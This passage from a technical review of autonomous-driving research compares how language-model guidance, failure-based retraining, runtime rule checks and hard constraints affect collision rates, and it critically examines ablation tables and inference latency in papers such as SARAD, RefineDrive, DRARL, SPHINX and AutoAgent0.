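SARAD, the system whose paper names the two causes, gives a deep Q-network extra knowledge and adds a separate check on actions. Wu and colleagues combine five parts:

1. A language model, Qwen-Plus, chooses the exploratory actions that a deep Q-network would normally pick at random. It does so less often as training proceeds.
2. A database stores about a fifth of the collision-free driving moments. Before the language model decides, a search adds the most similar stored moments to its prompt.
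3. After a collision, the system gives the model a prompt that names the failed action, forbids it and asks for another. The answer goes into the database, apparently without a rerun to check that it would have worked.
4. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the language model. The car earns an extra reward of about 0.2 × −log(1 − D), which encourages it to imitate the model. At D = 0.9 this is 0.46, more than the 0.4 that the paper's formula gives for driving at top speed.
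5. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters predicts whether an action will lead to a collision. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples from the last three frames before a collision and 20,000 from safe moments. If the predicted risk is too high, fixed rules such as emergency braking take over.

Retrieval and reflection supply knowledge, while the predictor can block a bad action regardless of its cause. Comparing versions with and without these parts is therefore a rough test of the causes of collisions. Each episode ends with a collision or after 40 seconds, so a longer average episode means fewer or later collisions. The table covers the second half of training. The paper describes this half as the last 80,000 steps, but elsewhere it gives the full length of training as 160,000 episodes.

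| Version | Average episode length |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-network alone | 23.25 s |
| With a predictor based on decision trees | 24.38 s |
| Discriminator reward added | 24.41 s |
| Retrieval added | 24.39 s |
| Language model as the predictor instead of decision trees | 24.88 s |

Retrieval made no difference, and nearly all the gain came with the two predictors. This is only weak evidence that a lack of stored experience did not limit the car, because the paper plots one training run per version and chance could easily produce differences of half a second. The first step probably also includes the language model's exploration, so it doesn't isolate the predictor's effect.

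These averages also come from training, when the cars are still exploring. The deep Q-network's exploration rate levels off at 5%. At about one decision per second, that means roughly one random action per episode, and a random lane change in traffic can cause a crash. In SARAD, the language model chooses the exploratory actions and the predictor checks them. Removing the random actions could account for the whole gain of 1.6 seconds, in which case the learned policy would be no safer. Testing both systems with exploration switched off would show whether it is safer.

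Wu and colleagues report no collision rate, but the average episode lengths imply a minimum. If every collision-free episode lasts 40 seconds, an average of 24.88 seconds means that at most 62% of episodes ended without a collision, and more than a third ended in one.

The reward figures add little because the total mostly measures episode length. Rewards average about 0.94 per step, although the paper's formula gives at most 0.4. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, which uses the same simulator, explains that the simulator rescales rewards to between 0 and 1. On that scale, a car receives at least 0.7 for each step without a collision, however it drives. Rescaling also makes reckless driving less attractive than the formula suggests. The overtaking gamble described earlier would raise the expected reward only if the crash risk were below about 15%, rather than the 40% implied by the formula.

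### Language-model guidance and slower driving

*Are LLMs The Way Forward?* reports how often cars avoid collisions. A deep Q-network drives the car using only the car's speed and the time to collision in three lanes. During training, one of two language models scores each action from 0 to 10, and the score becomes part of the reward. The trained network drives without the language model. The table shows results after 50,000 training steps, with the language model's score and the original reward weighted equally. A speed score of 0 means 20 metres per second, and a speed score of 1 means 30.

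| Driver | Highway, no collision | Highway, speed score | Merging, no collision | Merging, speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network alone | 89% | 0.68 | 73% | 0.74 |
| Gemma3-12B alone | 91% | 0.07 | 75% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-14B alone | 87% | 0.23 | 31% | 0.56 |
| Network trained with Gemma's scores | 99% | 0.26 | 98% | 0.34 |
| Network trained with Qwen's scores | 57% | 0.78 | 54% | 0.79 |

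Among the trained networks, the slower ones collided less. The network guided by Gemma avoided nearly all collisions but averaged about 23 metres per second on the highway. The one guided by Qwen drove faster than the unguided network and crashed far more often. Slow driving is artificially safer in this simulator because the other vehicles pull ahead and leave the road around the slow car empty. The guidance seems to have changed how much risk the networks took, so the results are weak evidence about whether missing knowledge or faulty inference causes collisions. Each network was also trained only once.

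The network trained without a language model also improved with more practice. Its collision-free rate on the highway rose from 63% at 20,000 steps to 89% at 50,000. This fits a coverage gap, but the network's speed score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.68.

The advantage of slow driving could inflate SARAD's results. Its predictor trained on equal numbers of safe and pre-collision moments, but safe moments are much more common in actual driving. If 5% of moments preceded a collision and the predictor classified 90% of each kind correctly, about two-thirds of its warnings would be false. Each false warning could slow the car, and in this simulator slowing also keeps the car away from traffic.

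### Training on a policy's own failures

A policy's own failures show which extra training it might need. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used them to improve a four-billion-parameter vision-language-action model. The model first planned paths for the scenes it had trained on, and a simulator picked out the paths that caused a collision or left the road. For each failure, a program described what went wrong, such as when the collision happened and with what. The program then searched a bank of human paths for one close to the failed path but safe in that scene, to use as the correction. The model was then trained to produce both the description and the corrected path.

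The next stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 2 to 2.75 points for safe paths and 0 to 1 for unsafe ones. Progress counted only for safe paths. In use, the model outputs a path without a diagnosis. The table shows scores on NAVSIM, where each planned path covers four seconds.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on the road | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving only | 98.6 | 95.8 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
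| Correction added | 98.7 | 96.4 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Reinforcement learning added, no correction | 97.8 | 97.7 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| Both added, but correction without diagnosis | 98.2 | 97.8 | 87.5 | 91.3 |
| Both added | 98.7 | 98.2 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

The overall score rose by four points, almost entirely because the car left the road less often and made more progress. The collision score barely changed. Reinforcement learning alone made the car travel further and collide more, and the correction stage prevented the increase in collisions.

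These failures occurred in scenes from the training data, so the model had already seen the human driver's path for each one and still planned a collision or drove off the road. The scenes were therefore not missing, although there may have been too few similar ones. Leaving out the diagnosis but keeping the corrected paths lowered the final collision score from 98.7 to 98.2. This suggests that the model learned more from an example when it also learned why the failed path was wrong. But the difference is small, and the paper doesn't report how much scores varied between training runs.

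Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, analysed 2,843 cases in which a human driver took over from an automated vehicle on real roads in Beijing or Guangzhou. In the CARLA simulator, they rebuilt 100 cases of a cyclist or pedestrian rushing across a junction and 100 of a car cutting in.

The method looks for unfamiliar movements. A model trained on the policy's past experience predicts where each road user will be one second later. A movement counts as unfamiliar if the model assigned the road user's actual position a probability below 0.01%, and the method treats the first such movement as the start of the problem. The policy then practises in variations of the scene. Some repeat the dangerous movement, while in others the traffic develops differently from that point on.

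Zhou and colleagues trained on fewer than 5% of the cases and tested on all of them. A policy trained on unchanged replays of the recordings collided in 45% of the crossing cases and 42% of the cut-in cases. With DRARL, the rates were 0% and 6%, though the car got stuck in another 18% and 13%. Training on variations of one kind of dangerous movement prevented collisions that training on replays did not, which fits a coverage gap. Starting the variations when the driver took over brought almost no improvement, because the policy's mistake usually came earlier.

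However, DRARL is based on the assumption that every failure of the policy begins with an unfamiliar movement. If everyone moves as expected and the policy still drives badly, the method classes the takeover as casual and leaves the policy unchanged. It would therefore miss a reasoning error in familiar traffic. Zhou and colleagues report that it correctly recognised 92.5% of casual takeovers, but they used 2,400 frames of normal driving as the casual takeovers, which don't test for such errors.

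*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looks for faults inside the policy instead. It measures which parts of the image influence the controls, how uncertain the controls are, and how abruptly they change. A vision-language model turns these measurements into a diagnosis, and another language model writes new training scenarios based on it. In one case, when a car approached on the wrong side of the road, the policy kept the throttle slightly open and braked only in the last frame before the collision. After retraining, it braked early, at about 40% of full force.

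Do and colleagues conclude that missing visual information alone did not cause the failures, because the policy observed the other car but responded too late. This fits the description of a reasoning error, but the failures also meet the definition of a coverage gap, because they were repaired by training each policy on more scenarios with its usual learning method.

Retraining four driving models on scenarios from a method that diagnoses the policy raised their average success rates from 22–37% to 86–93%. Retraining on scenarios from two methods that do not diagnose the policy raised them to 42–54% with one method and 58–70% with the other. Success meant finishing without any infraction, and the paper gives no separate collision rate. The test combined difficult scenarios from all three methods, and the paper doesn't say whether any of them were also used in retraining. Some of the improvement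 may therefore come from training on scenarios that were also in the test.

### Checking paths at run time

*AutoAgent0* leaves the driving model unchanged and adds software that checks its output. A separate detector builds a description of the scene, and a rule-based program scores each proposed path:

score = collision gate × road gate × pedestrian gate × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × lane keeping) / 12

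The collision and pedestrian gates are 0 for a predicted violation and 1 otherwise, while the road gate can also be 0.5. The other terms range from 0 to 1, and a path passes if it scores at least 0.43. If no path passes, the car brakes. In the full version, a vision-language model first chooses one of 15 kinds of recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing on the left, and the program checks the resulting path.

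The table shows what each part added to SparseDriveV2, a driving model that uses only cameras, on the Fail2Drive routes.

| Version | Collisions per route | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| Rule checks added | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| Improved scene description added | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| Recovery planning added | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| Full version with exact scene data from the simulator | 0.110 | 90.3% |

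Rule checks alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the success rate fell slightly because the car often stopped and did not start again. Comparing camera and lidar data improved the scene description by revealing missed road users and removing false detections. Recovery planning got the car moving again, but collisions almost tripled because passing an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it.

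In the last row, three-quarters of the full version's collisions remained even with exact scene data, so most of them probably had a cause other than faulty perception, such as a wrong forecast or a poor manoeuvre. The large gain from rule checks is harder to interpret because the checks had information that the driving model lacked. Their detector used lidar and had extra training on pedestrians and obstacles.

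Another comparison does isolate the effect of extra information. When the first recovery plan failed the check, the vision-language model could try again, up to three calls in total. The success rate was 77.3% when the prompt stayed the same and 83.4% when it also explained why earlier plans had failed. The model and its training were the same, so the improvement came from the extra information about the current situation. However, collisions also rose with the added explanation, from 0.125 to 0.145 per route.

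The choice of language model mattered less for success than for collisions.

| Model that chooses the recovery manoeuvre | Collisions per route | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.210 | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.125 | 83.4% |

In one example, Qwen, Opus and Astra all had trouble with a vehicle that blocked the road. Qwen repeatedly misjudged the vehicle's movement and the space around it, and the drive ended with a collision and a timeout. Opus reversed after failed attempts to get past, which made room for another try. Astra also misjudged the vehicle's movement at first, but it braked and waited, then corrected itself and drove around. A cautious first action can therefore prevent a reasoning error from causing a collision.

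Simpler safety layers reduced success. On 160 routes, the driving model alone succeeded 64% of the time. Adding a rule that requests braking at unsafe distances lowered this to 56%, and a monitor that slows the car when the driving model is uncertain lowered it to 46%. Such a monitor would detect coverage gaps well if unfamiliar situations always made a model uncertain, but in one run its warning was too brief to trigger braking, and the car hit a pedestrian.

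### Hard constraints and unforeseen cases

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the driving policy in two to apply the hard constraints mentioned earlier. The learned part outputs "desires": a target speed, a position across the road and, for each nearby vehicle, whether to give way, go first or keep clear. A planner with no learned parts finds the path that best fits these desires, rejecting any path that leaves the road or comes close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time. The policy can therefore learn to merge or overtake without experiencing rare accidents.

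The protection depends on the predictions and on how far ahead the planner looks. In the paper's merging example, a path covers one second, but a car travelling at 16 metres per second needs 2.3 seconds to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared. A path could satisfy the constraints and still leave the car unable to avoid a collision a moment later, unless the constraints also cover the time after the path ends. The paper demonstrates the design in simulation but gives no collision rates or comparison with other methods.

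Fixed rules can also have gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves warn that handling every case by hand would probably make a policy too simplistic. With SparseDriveV2, the rules in AutoAgent0 check only whether a path ends on the road, so the middle could cross a pavement. Full marks for progress and lane keeping give a score of 7/12, or 0.58, which can outweigh a predicted near-collision with a vehicle. When no recovery manoeuvre fits a tight space, the car stops. More training data would not fix these faults, since a programmer has to change the rules.

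General constraints avoid part of this problem. A rule against entering space that another object will occupy applies equally to a deer, a pedestrian or a hay bale, as long as the detector finds it. This may explain why AutoAgent0 nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. Traffic law is harder to express as general constraints. A rule against crossing a red light would keep the car waiting even when a worker waves it through, unless someone had written an exception.

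### Distance travelled during inference

A correct decision can still come too late. *DriVLMe* (Huang, Sansom and colleagues, 2024) lists "unacceptable inference time" among the weaknesses of its language-model driver. Measurements from *AutoAgent0* show how far a car would travel while newer systems compute.

| Computation | Median time | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
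| Rule check of one path | 0.012 s | 0.2 m | 0.3 m |
| Path planning by SparseDriveV2 | 0.40 s | 5.5 m | 11 m |
| Recovery choice by GPT-6 Astra | 4.4 s | 61 m | 121 m |
| Recovery choice by Claude Opus 5 | 4.7 s | 65 m | 130 m |
| Recovery choice by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.9 s | 123 m | 247 m |

Qwen ran on a shared graphics processor without some of the usual optimisations, so it could be faster in another setup. But the car in the parked-van example needed 21 metres to stop, and it would travel about three times that distance before even the fastest of the three models answered. A car on the road would therefore have to brake first and use the answer afterwards.

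The simulator paused while the model chose a recovery manoeuvre, so the collision figures assume that the choice takes no time. The paper acknowledges that these figures do not show that the car would be protected during a real delay. Running the same routes without the pause would show how many collisions the delay causes.

SARAD largely avoids the problem by using its large language model mainly during training. Its small predictor should be fast because it outputs a single digit without written reasoning, but Wu and colleagues don't report its speed.

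### Interventions that leave the cause open

Suppose three cars each approach a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. The first car's policy was trained on too few examples of this situation. The second car's policy estimates the danger correctly but doesn't slow the car. The third car's policy selects braking but outputs a path at full speed. In each car, a safety layer compares the path with the pedestrian's position, rejects the path and brakes in time. The safety layer's log is the same for all three cars, although the first had a coverage gap and the other two made different reasoning errors.

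Diagnosis could still start from the log, because it identifies the scene and the rejected path. Researchers could replay the scene without the layer and apply the tests described earlier, such as supplying exact object positions or retraining on similar scenes.

A safety layer can also create a coverage gap if it operates during training, as in SARAD. It replaces some dangerous actions before they lead to a crash, so the policy gets less experience of emergencies. The policy could then drive well with the layer on but, with it off, crash more often than a policy trained without one. Wu and colleagues do not report a test with the layer switched off.
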